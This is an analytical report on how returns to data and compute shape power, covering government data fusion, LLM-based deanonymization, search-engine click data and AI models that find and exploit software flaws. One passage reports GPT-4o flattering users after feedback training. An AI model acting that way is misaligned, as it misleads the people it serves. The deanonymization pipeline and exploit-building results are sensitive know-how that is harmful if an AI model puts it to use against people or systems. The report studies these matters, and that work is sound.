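Two files can be much more useful together than apart. Immigration officers can do little with a list of people to find if they have no addresses, and a file of addresses doesn't tell them whom to look for. The number of possible pairings among *n* sources is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so five sources give 10 pairings and 50 give 1,225. If every pairing were equally valuable, ten times as many sources would be worth about 122 times as much. In the formula $Y = kC^a$, with sources in place of compute, that is an exponent of about 2.1.

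The number of possible pairings between files overstates the gain from joining them, because sources overlap and contain errors, and matching sometimes links the wrong people. In an invented example, each file holds a random fifth of the facts an analyst wants about someone, and each file after the first has a 2 percent chance of attaching another person's record. The example illustrates how far the number of pairings can mislead.

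| Sources | Pairings | Wanted facts found | Chance that every link is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 67% | 92% |
| 10 | 45 | 89% | 83% |
| 50 | 1,225 | nearly 100% | 37% |

Joining 50 sources instead of five yields only 1.5 times as many facts, and most profiles then include something about the wrong person. A reliable common key would reduce the false matches, but the sources would still overlap.

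Errors matter most when the people an agency is looking for are rare. Swenson and Hussein (2026) reported in *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* that at least 25 states had used the expanded SAVE to scan at least 67 million voter registrations. Suppose that one registration in 10,000 belonged to a noncitizen and that the system failed to confirm 1 percent of citizens. It would flag at most 6,700 noncitizens and about 670,000 citizens. Scanning twice as many registrations would double both numbers, and 99 percent of the flags would still be wrong.

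### How few facts single someone out

Identifying a person takes few linked facts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known results. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87 percent of the US population. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four points in space and time could single out 95 percent of the people in mobile phone data.

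A rough calculation shows why Sweeney's number is so high. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders make about 58,400 combinations. If a ZIP code has 8,500 residents spread evenly over them, the chance that nobody else shares a given resident's combination is

$$e^{-8500/58400} \approx 0.86$$

Returns to more data therefore diminish quickly if the only goal is to identify someone. Once only one candidate is left, another file can't narrow the search, though it can still add to what the analyst knows about that person.

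Singling someone out doesn't reveal their name, however. A phone that spends every night at the same house has a unique trace, but an analyst still needs a list of who lives there. Phone data may be for sale, but governments usually hold the most complete registers of names, addresses and birth dates.

### Maven and the labour of targeting

The US military uses data fusion in its Maven Smart System to find and strike targets. The system brings satellite images, drone video, radar and other feeds together on one map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Computer-vision models label possible targets, and analysts check the labels. A user can then compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack and watch the result. The data company Palantir is the system's main builder.

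In 2024, the version that US Central Command used drew on 179 data sources, which makes 15,931 possible pairings. Nobody has shown that its value grew nearly as fast as the number of pairings. The documented gain is mainly saved labour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If that was typical, software that did all of the collecting would give them about 33 times as much time for analysis, and adding more feeds could not increase that gain.

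The best-known estimate of the saving comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one exercise in June 2023. She concluded that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of the cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and was widely considered the most efficient in US military history.

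Maven probably doesn't account for all of this hundredfold reduction in staff. The corps was firing at practice targets, whereas the earlier cell was fighting a war, and communications and weapons had twenty years to improve in between. More recently, CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That figure doesn't show whether the military chose the right targets.

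Data feeds were harder to get than software. Probasco counted at least 21 companies that had contributed to Maven, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. A contractor brought companies in and dropped them as needed. But without Maven, the Army units that coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to images from military and commercial satellites. A company could have written equally good targeting software and still lacked the data to use it.

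Forethought saw a coup leader's need for other people's help as a safeguard. Saving labour also weakens that safeguard, because a commander with a staff of 20 has far fewer people to persuade than one with a staff of 2,000.

### Joined federal records in the United States

American civilian agencies have held enormous files on the population for decades, and the law has been the main obstacle to joining those files. After the Watergate scandal, for example, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing tax information with other agencies except under strict conditions. Since 2025, the Trump administration has tried to link many more of these files, largely to enforce immigration law and check voters, and the results have depended on the courts.

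In July 2025, the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of as many as 1.28 million people. ICE was supposed to supply an address for each taxpayer first, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real ZIP code (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The IRS released 47,289 records, less than 4 percent of the number requested, before a judge stopped it. An appeals court upheld the injunction on 8 September 2026.

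The appeals court objected, among other things, that the IRS had automated the review of millions of records without examining any individual request. Skipping individual review is also why the process took so little labor. If officials had spent 15 minutes on each of the 1.28 million requests, the work would have occupied 160 people full time for a year. A legal requirement for individual review can therefore remove most of the economies of scale without limiting the software.

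Transfers of government records are hard to reverse, as a case involving health data shows. In December 2025, a federal judge in California allowed ICE to receive certain details from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. In January 2026, officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* that ICE then passed the file to Palantir, which operates an app that shows agents the addresses of people they may deport.

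The judge paused the sharing in late May. ICE was supposed to delete the file, but in July it found that half a dozen users still had copies, and an official acknowledged that the agency couldn't be sure it would find every version. Medicaid officials had also sent ICE the same file again by mistake. Because records are so easy to copy, a court order issued after a transfer is much less effective than one that prevents it.

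A district judge ruled in June 2026 that the expanded SAVE system was unlawful, and on 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused to let it continue during the appeal. Three weeks later, the Supreme Court allowed the government to use SAVE while the case goes on, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The vote was 6–3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026).

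The majority relied on a 1996 law that stops officials from restricting the exchange of citizenship and immigration information with DHS, and thought this law probably overrides the privacy rules the challengers cited. The Supreme Court also accepted that the system could harm people. One voter in Louisiana had become a citizen, but her Social Security record didn't show it, so she would probably have had to prove her citizenship again.

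The ruling is a prediction about the appeal and could still be wrong. Courts have also sided with the government in other cases. A New York judge declined to block a plan by the Department of Health and Human Services to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies, finding that the challengers hadn't shown irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

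Across these cases, the government's technical ability to join files changed very little, while its legal ability to do so changed from one month to the next. Because the growth of this capability depended mainly on what the law allowed, computing budgets and model quality would have been poor predictors of it.

### How police data helped Chinese companies

Government data can also strengthen the companies that process it. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studies this in China's facial-recognition industry, where companies that work for the police often gain access to surveillance video.

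The researchers had to separate the effect of the data from everything else that comes with a police contract, such as money, prestige and official connections. They compared contracts that gave access to a lot of data with those that gave access to little, estimating the amount from each public security agency's capacity to collect surveillance video. If both kinds of contract bring similar money and connections, any difference in what companies later produce is more likely to come from the data.

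The study used a triple-differences design, which compares the change in companies' output after an event between two groups, then subtracts the same comparison for cases that the cause in question shouldn't affect. Companies with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software than companies with data-scarce ones, and the difference was statistically significant.

In an earlier working paper, Beraja and colleagues attribute this to economies of scope. A company that trains an algorithm on police video can also sell the algorithm to a shopping centre, because using the video for one product doesn't use it up. They found that contracts with more data led to more software for both government and private customers.

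*AI-tocracy*, a related study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that governments also benefit. Local unrest in China led governments to buy more facial-recognition AI, and these purchases then suppressed unrest. The government gains control, the companies gain data and customers, and the government can buy better technology the next time. This is the clearest evidence here that returns to data can reinforce political power, because the study measured an effect on protest as well as on the technology.

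This evidence still covers only one technology in one country. The effect on companies shows that the state controlled an input they couldn't easily obtain elsewhere. In many areas, as Beraja and colleagues point out, government data far exceed what private companies collect. The effect doesn't show that a few companies came to dominate the market, because a government could give many companies access to its data.

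### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Claude tested how much control a developer has over a government that uses its model. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Claude has supplied Maven's language-model functions, which let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official said these functions made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

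While renegotiating its July 2025 contract with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked for the right to "any lawful use" of Claude. CSIS reports that Anthropic refused to drop terms restricting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon's response was lawful. In August, a California judge found that the supply chain risk label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still let the Pentagon stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, according to Popular AI (2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 in a parallel case that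 the Pentagon had lawfully applied the label under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Anthropic had some practical control over how the government used Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court found restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon also couldn't replace Claude quickly. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said that the department had depended on a single AI supplier and that connecting another to classified systems would take a lot of work.

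But the department had other suppliers. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide their models on classified networks, though CSIS couldn't establish which of these models, if any, would run in Maven. Anthropic could withhold its model, but it had no control over the satellites, the intelligence records or the decision to strike. The government could do without Claude much more easily than any company could replace those.

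Competition between developers protects customers, but it also weakens a developer that refuses to help with something it considers dangerous. If Claude had been far better than every alternative, Anthropic's refusal would have hindered the Pentagon more. But a private company would then have had a kind of veto over military policy, which is also a form of concentrated power.

The dispute was about what the contract would permit. It doesn't establish that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and different laws govern what the military may do at home.

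### What private investigators can do cheaply

Data fusion also happens outside government. Data brokers gather personal records from many places and sell them. Open-source investigators can identify a military unit or a suspect from public photographs, satellite images and social media posts. Even Maven uses images from commercial satellites. Language models now make some of this work very cheap.

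Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify the person behind an online account. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with ordinary web search then tried to identify each person from a summary of their posts. It got 226 right (67 percent), named the wrong person 25 times, and declined to guess in most of the remaining cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

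The researchers also built a pipeline for much larger sets of accounts. A model extracts details such as interests and writing style, a search based on numerical summaries of the text finds likely matches, and a stronger model reasons about the best candidates. A final step estimates how likely each match is to be correct. When they required 99 percent of matches to be correct, the pipeline linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method. Without the reasoning step, the pipeline linked only 4.4 percent, so most of the gain came from a model good enough to compare candidates.

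The test accounts were probably easier than average to identify, because their owners had chosen to reveal who they were. On a harder task, linking Reddit users across film discussion groups, the pipeline found only 2.8 percent of matches at the same level of accuracy. False matches also become a bigger problem when most people can't be identified. If only one account in ten were identifiable, and the agent still identified the same share of those and made about seven wrong guesses per 100 accounts overall, it would name 67 people correctly and 74 incorrectly per 1,000 accounts.

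At these prices, attempting to identify a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million. A large company, a criminal group or a small country could afford that, and a jealous former partner could afford to try to identify one account. The cost per person is roughly the same for a large operation as for a small one, so identifying people is unlikely to be a capability that only a few actors can hold.

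A government can act on an identification in ways that are much harder for others to copy than the identification itself. A private investigator who learns the name behind an account can expose or harass that person, and may be able to buy an old address from a broker. An immigration agency can look the same person up in records that the law forbids others to see, then send officers to arrest them. Cheaper identification could make those records more valuable, because the agency could connect them to years of public posts that were previously too expensive to attribute.

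## Web search and the value of proprietary user data

A search engine gets exclusive records from its users, whose queries and clicks show which pages they wanted. Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches, so it sees far more of these clicks than any rival. Economists and courts have argued for years about whether that data keeps Google dominant, which makes search the best-documented test of whether private data entrenches a leading company.

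### The feedback loop

A search engine tracks how often people click each result for a query and ranks the popular ones higher. Better results attract more users, whose clicks improve the results further. A rival with fewer users improves more slowly, even if its engineers are just as good.

A simple formula shows when this loop matters. Suppose that 1 percent more users makes the results *d* percent better, and that 1 percent better results attract *u* percent more users. An initial gain in users then brings a second gain *du* times as large, and so on, which adds up to

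$$\text{total gain}=\frac{\text{initial gain}}{1-du}$$

If *du* is 0.5, the loop doubles every gain, while at 0.01 it raises a 10 percent gain only to 10.1 percent. At 1 or above, the gains never die out and the market tips to one company. Much of the dispute about Google is over how large *d* and *u* are.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated the link from data to quality using logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing for a year and measured how often users clicked on the top result. People who search for a news story early may click more than people who search for it later, so the researchers counted only the changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different page at the top. After *n* searches for a query, the click-through rate is

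$$r=\alpha+\beta\,\frac{n^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}$$

where α is the starting rate, β is 0.0056 and θ is 0.946. If θ were exactly 1, every doubling of the data would add the same amount. The table shows what the estimates imply.

| Searches for the query | Rise in click-through rate since the first search | Average rise per extra search since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 points | 0.15 points |
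| 100 | 2.9 points | 0.017 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 0.002 points |
| 10,000 | 6.7 points | 0.0002 points |

When thousands of people type a query every day, another search soon adds almost nothing, but it adds more when few people ever type the query. Over 12 months, nearly 39 percent of Bing's searches were for terms that people had searched fewer than 100 times.

Doubling the data for a query raises its click-through rate by roughly half a percentage point, compared with Bing's average rate of 23.5 percent. In the formula $Y=kC^a$, with data in place of compute, this gives an exponent of about 0.03. Allcott and colleagues predict that if Bing had all of Google's click data, its average rate would rise to 24.8 percent, which means users would click on the top result in about one more search out of every 77.

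### Rare queries and personal histories

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how the amount of user data affects search results. In April 2020, Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, produced results for the same 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of its click data, from 0.1 percent to 100 percent, and kept everything else about the search engine the same. For about a tenth of the queries, human raters who didn't know where the results came from scored them on a seven-point scale.

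For common queries, search quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20 percent of its data, and the results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was still rising when Cliqz used all of it, and the results were clearly worse than Google's. People typed each rare query only about once a week, but together these queries made up 74 percent of the traffic.

The experiment may overstate how much rare queries depend on data. To simulate having half the data, Cliqz halved the number of clicks on each link and rounded down. A link with 1,000 clicks kept 500, but a link with one click always lost it, whereas a random half of the data would have included that click half the time. But Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts of data, and doing so would probably have made the results even worse.

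Cliqz had also found a partial way around the feedback loop. Its browser software recorded the searches users made on any search engine, including Google, with the users' names removed. Still, shortly after the experiment, the company announced that it was closing.

A search engine can also learn about a person across many queries. Schäfer and Sapi found in *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023) that these personal histories make other data more valuable. Their Yahoo logs from July 2010 contained about 80 million searches by 29 million users for 67,000 keywords (*Data Network Effects*, an earlier draft from 2019). Results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo knew more about those people. For example, when a programmer searches for "python" and clicks on a page about the language, the search engine learns what other programmers probably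 want only if it knows that this user is a programmer.

Diminishing returns on each keyword therefore don't rule out a lasting advantage for the company that knows its users best. But Yahoo didn't assign long histories to people at random, and heavy users may differ in other ways. Schäfer and Sapi also cite Chiou and Tucker (2017), who found no sign that results got worse when search engines kept personal data for less time, though using less detailed data.

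The studies broadly agree on the shape of the curve. Allcott and colleagues interpret the Yahoo results as showing that click-through rate rose by 3 to 5 percentage points between 1 search and 5,000. Their own estimate for Bing is 6.1 points.

Outside search, *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari et al., 2019) studied Amazon's forecasts of retail demand. The forecasts improved as a product's sales history grew, with diminishing returns, but data on more products in the same category made no noticeable difference. A small shop can also get a longer history by waiting, but it lacks Amazon's huge range of products. Amazon's size therefore seems to have helped its forecasts very little. Search is probably different, since search engines use clicks on one query to improve results for similar ones.

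### Whether better results bring more users

The loop also depends on users noticing better results and switching. To test this, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 American desktop users in spring 2024 and recorded their searches with a browser extension. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and stayed for two months.

When the researchers asked Google users which search engine they wanted and helped them set it up, only 1.2 percent chose Bing. But 58 percent accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and a third of those chose to keep it afterwards. Most who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. The researchers paid another group to switch for only two days, and 46 percent of those who accepted were still using Bing two months later. Some preferred it, while others had forgotten to change back or didn't want to make the effort.

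The extension reversed the order of the results on every page for some Bing users. These users rated the results as worse, but Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The margin of error includes anything from no effect to a 9-point fall.

Allcott and colleagues then combined both links in a model of competition between Google and Bing in the American desktop market. The feedback loop increased the effect of most policies on market share by only about 1 percent, which corresponds to a *du* of about 0.01. The table shows some of their simulations.

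| Change | Google's share | Gain to consumers per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Google gives Bing its click data | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Chrome users choose a search engine at installation | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | $0.06 |
| Users know both engines' quality and always choose freely | 75.8% | $5.92 |

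In this model, Google's position depends much more on people never trying Bing than on the data their clicks generate. That would also explain why Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. The researchers call their data-sharing result speculative because the estimates behind it rely on strong assumptions, but the effect stayed small even when they assumed the strongest response to quality that their data allowed. Microsoft supplied the logs, and one of the five authors has worked as a litigation consultant for Google.

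### United States v. Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and he gave scale a much larger role than Allcott and colleagues do. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Bing did in more than 17 years. In one analysis of 3.7 million different query phrases, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. Mehta concluded that Google's exclusive default agreements had helped preserve its monopoly, in part by denying rivals the queries they needed to compete.

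The comparison shows how many phrases Google sees that Bing doesn't, but it counts each phrase once, no matter how many people typed it. It is therefore a poor measure of how much worse Bing's results are for a typical search.

The court and the economists also drew different lessons from the same internal Google study, which suggested that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing much revenue. Mehta saw this as a sign of monopoly power, because a company with real competitors would fear losing users. For the feedback loop, the study suggests that *u* is small, since users who stay with Google when its results get worse probably won't switch to Bing when Bing improves.

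The legal question is also easier than the economic one. The government had to show that Google's conduct was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to its monopoly, but not how much market share Bing would have gained with more data. Mehta could therefore be right about the law even if Bing would have gained almost none.

In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default placement, and he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some of its data on how users interact with results, though not its advertising data, and to sell them search results for a limited period. Such access could matter to a small rival. Klein and colleagues report that when a smaller Chinese search engine lost access to the market leader's search suggestions, clicks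 on its own suggestions fell by 4.6 percent.

The government and Google have both appealed. In July 2026, government enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states warned that if that decision stands, Google could "buy tomorrow's defaults" with the profits of its past conduct (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). In October, Google asked the court to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral arguments as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search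 Appeal*).

The parties are still fighting over how to carry out the remedy. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has accused the enforcers in the trial court of proposing measures that go beyond Mehta's order. It is therefore too early to tell from the remedy whether shared data makes rivals more competitive.

### Why the studies disagree

Klein and colleagues call data sharing a necessary condition for competition in search, while Allcott and colleagues predict that it would have little effect. They differ partly because Klein and colleagues studied Cliqz, which was tiny, and Allcott and colleagues studied Bing, which is large. Suppose that Google has seen a query 5,000 times. On the curve for Bing, Google's data would raise the click-through rate by 1.8 points for a rival that had seen the query 600 times, but by 5.1 points for one that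 had seen it five times. Data sharing could therefore do little for Bing and still help a newcomer a great deal.

They also measured different things. Klein and colleagues showed that more data improves results for rare queries, but they didn't test whether better results would make users switch. They note that global market shares barely changed in the year and a half after Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and added ChatGPT to Bing in 2023, and suggest that this shows the importance of data relative to algorithms. But market shares would also have barely changed if Bing had become much better and Google's users had never tried it.

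Data may also discourage investment, an effect that Allcott and colleagues leave out of their model. Klein and colleagues draw on a theory by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which user data makes innovation cheaper. If a small company brings out a better search engine, the market leader can copy it at lower cost and regain its lead. Investors expect this, so they don't fund the small company, and the leader then has less reason to innovate too. A survey of people's choices between two existing search engines can't measure this effect because it leaves out search engines that were never built.

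The history of web search partly supports this theory. Google overtook Yahoo with an algorithm that ranked pages by the links between them and needed no user data. Google started using click logs in about 2001 and led the market by 2003. No newcomer has displaced it since, but that could be because of its default agreements, its brand or the cost of indexing the web.

### Usage data from chatbots and coding agents

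Chatbots and coding agents record what people ask for and how they respond. There is much less public evidence on the value of this data than on the value of search data, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, reported in September 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had to ignore fewer bad ones. This improvement is useful, but it doesn't show how much worse the model would have been with a tenth of the users.

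User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had started flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. This account is more convincing than most company statements because OpenAI was admitting a mistake. People can like a model's answer because it tells them something false that they want to hear, whereas a click on a search result usually means that the page looked relevant.

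xAI's quick rise is indirect evidence that a new developer can do without a large stock of conversations. Developers also can't train on everything they see. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both excluded business customers' data from training by default, although Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to use their chats and coding sessions. The companies that pay most for a coding agent may therefore contribute the least data.

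A strong feedback loop is still most likely to develop in coding agents. An agent can observe whether its program passes the tests and whether the user keeps the changes, and both are better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up. Long projects also vary much more than searches do, so they may resemble rare queries, for which more data keeps helping. But a developer with few users and enough compute can have its agents practise on public code or tasks it generates itself.

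## Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was too good at breaking into software. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that let an outsider crash a program, read its data or take control of it), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

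Anthropic instead gave access to the model to defenders such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws. Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models before long, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

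According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company added about 150 organisations to the project. In October it opened a programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models.

For several months, a private company therefore decided who could use what it considered a major advance in hacking. This resembles the exclusive access that worries Forethought, although Anthropic used it for defence. How much power this access gave Anthropic depends on how far Mythos was ahead of models that anyone could use. That lead differs between three parts of hacking: detection (noticing a flaw in code), exploitation (turning the flaw into a working attack, or exploit), and operation at scale (attacking many organisations without getting caught).

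### Detection with cheap models

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort disputed how much of this required an expensive model. Fort works for AISLE, a company that sells AI systems for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. He isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, while Mythos Preview cost at least $25 per million once the free credits ran out.

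The models' results varied on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The prompt hinted at the kind of mistake to look for. One open-weight model worked out the whole problem, another worked out most of it, and a third, which had done well on FreeBSD, labeled the code safe. Fort concluded that no model is best at every security task and that a company's advantage comes from the system it builds around the models.

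The main criticism is that Fort's test left out the search. Showing a model the right piece of code avoids most of the cost of finding a flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the showcased flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search cost about 400 times as much as that run, though it also produced several dozen other findings.

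The other problem was false alarms. After a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran six of the models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code but also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, and only one model was right every time.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that flagged all ten, along with two-thirds of the safe functions, would produce 6,660 false alarms. Repaired code is an unusually hard test because it closely resembles the flawed version, but even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would give about 100 false alarms for ten real flaws. A larger model doesn't necessarily solve this. Fort found that several small models did better than most of the expensive ones on a simple exercise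 in recognising safe code.

Semgrep, which also sells code scanners, describes a fuller test in *Needles and haystacks*. It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Three were leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and the other two were DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. None correctly identified either flaw, and they still mostly failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. The models Fort tested may have done better partly because he also explained how the FreeBSD function fitted into the system. Semgrep's result suggests that Mythos was ahead of other expensive models, not just the cheap ones.

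AISLE responded by automating the search. The scanner in AISLE's *System Over Model* sends every file in a program to OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, then uses weak models to filter out false alarms. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that a scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel found the showcased flaw at up to 600 times lower cost than Mythos. The scan also found new flaws, which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed and fixed. AISLE is promoting its own product, but the new flaws are stronger evidence than the showcased one because AISLE couldn't have known where they were. AISLE doesn't claim that the scanner found the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

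A programmer outside the company tried the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* reports that both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run gave a different result. Inconsistency matters less when the model is cheap because, as Semgrep points out, a model that costs a tenth as much can make ten attempts for the same money.

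Results from real software are mixed as well. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, said Mythos found only one minor flaw in it, but Firefox's developers credited the model with finding 271 of the 423 security flaws they fixed in April 2026. cURL is a small program that experts and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, so it probably had fewer flaws left to find.

Returns to model size look low for finding ordinary flaws. A small company can check every file with a cheap model and make up for its mistakes by repeating the search. A stronger model is still better at finding subtle flaws, though nobody has shown how much better when the weaker model runs inside a good scanner.

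### Building a working exploit

Mythos had a clearer lead in exploitation. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 the same set of Firefox flaws. Opus produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say this ability was one of the main reasons for restricting the model. Semgrep's *Mythos* also describes exploit building as the model's biggest advance. Fort's test provides no evidence against this, because the models he tested discussed how an exploit might work but never had to build one.

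Mythos could exploit fewer different flaws than the number 181 suggests. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile commentary, quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, the success rate fell from 72.4 percent to 4.4 percent. The 181 figure probably comes from the same experiment, since 181 is 72.4 percent of 250. The commentary concludes that Mythos was no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, on the remaining flaws.

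Another of Anthropic's tests casts doubt on that conclusion. The company ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs. Mythos gained complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did not gain complete control of any. Ten successes in about 7,000 runs is a low rate, but an attacker may need only a few to get into valuable systems.

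According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos's ability to build exploits came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic didn't train it specifically for this. If Carlini and colleagues are right, a developer that wants the best exploit-building model needs something close to the best general-purpose model, and the compute to train it. Returns to training compute therefore look high, especially around the point where a model's exploits start to work.

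The lead didn't last long. Blake Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a public test of exploit building. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's developer published its parameters at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a model the company released to paying customers in September scored 100 percent on the same test.

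### What more inference compute buys

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how much hacking ability improves when someone spends more on running a model. In work with the security company Irregular, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model could use on each attempt:

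$$S = s_0 + b\log_2 T$$

S is the success rate, T is the number of tokens, and b is the gain in S from each doubling of T. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, reaching 50 percent would take about 660 million tokens.

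These are steeply diminishing returns, but the attempts are cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Allowing more tokens per attempt lowers the cost per success at first, because more runs have time to finish, but eventually raises it, because the extra tokens prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

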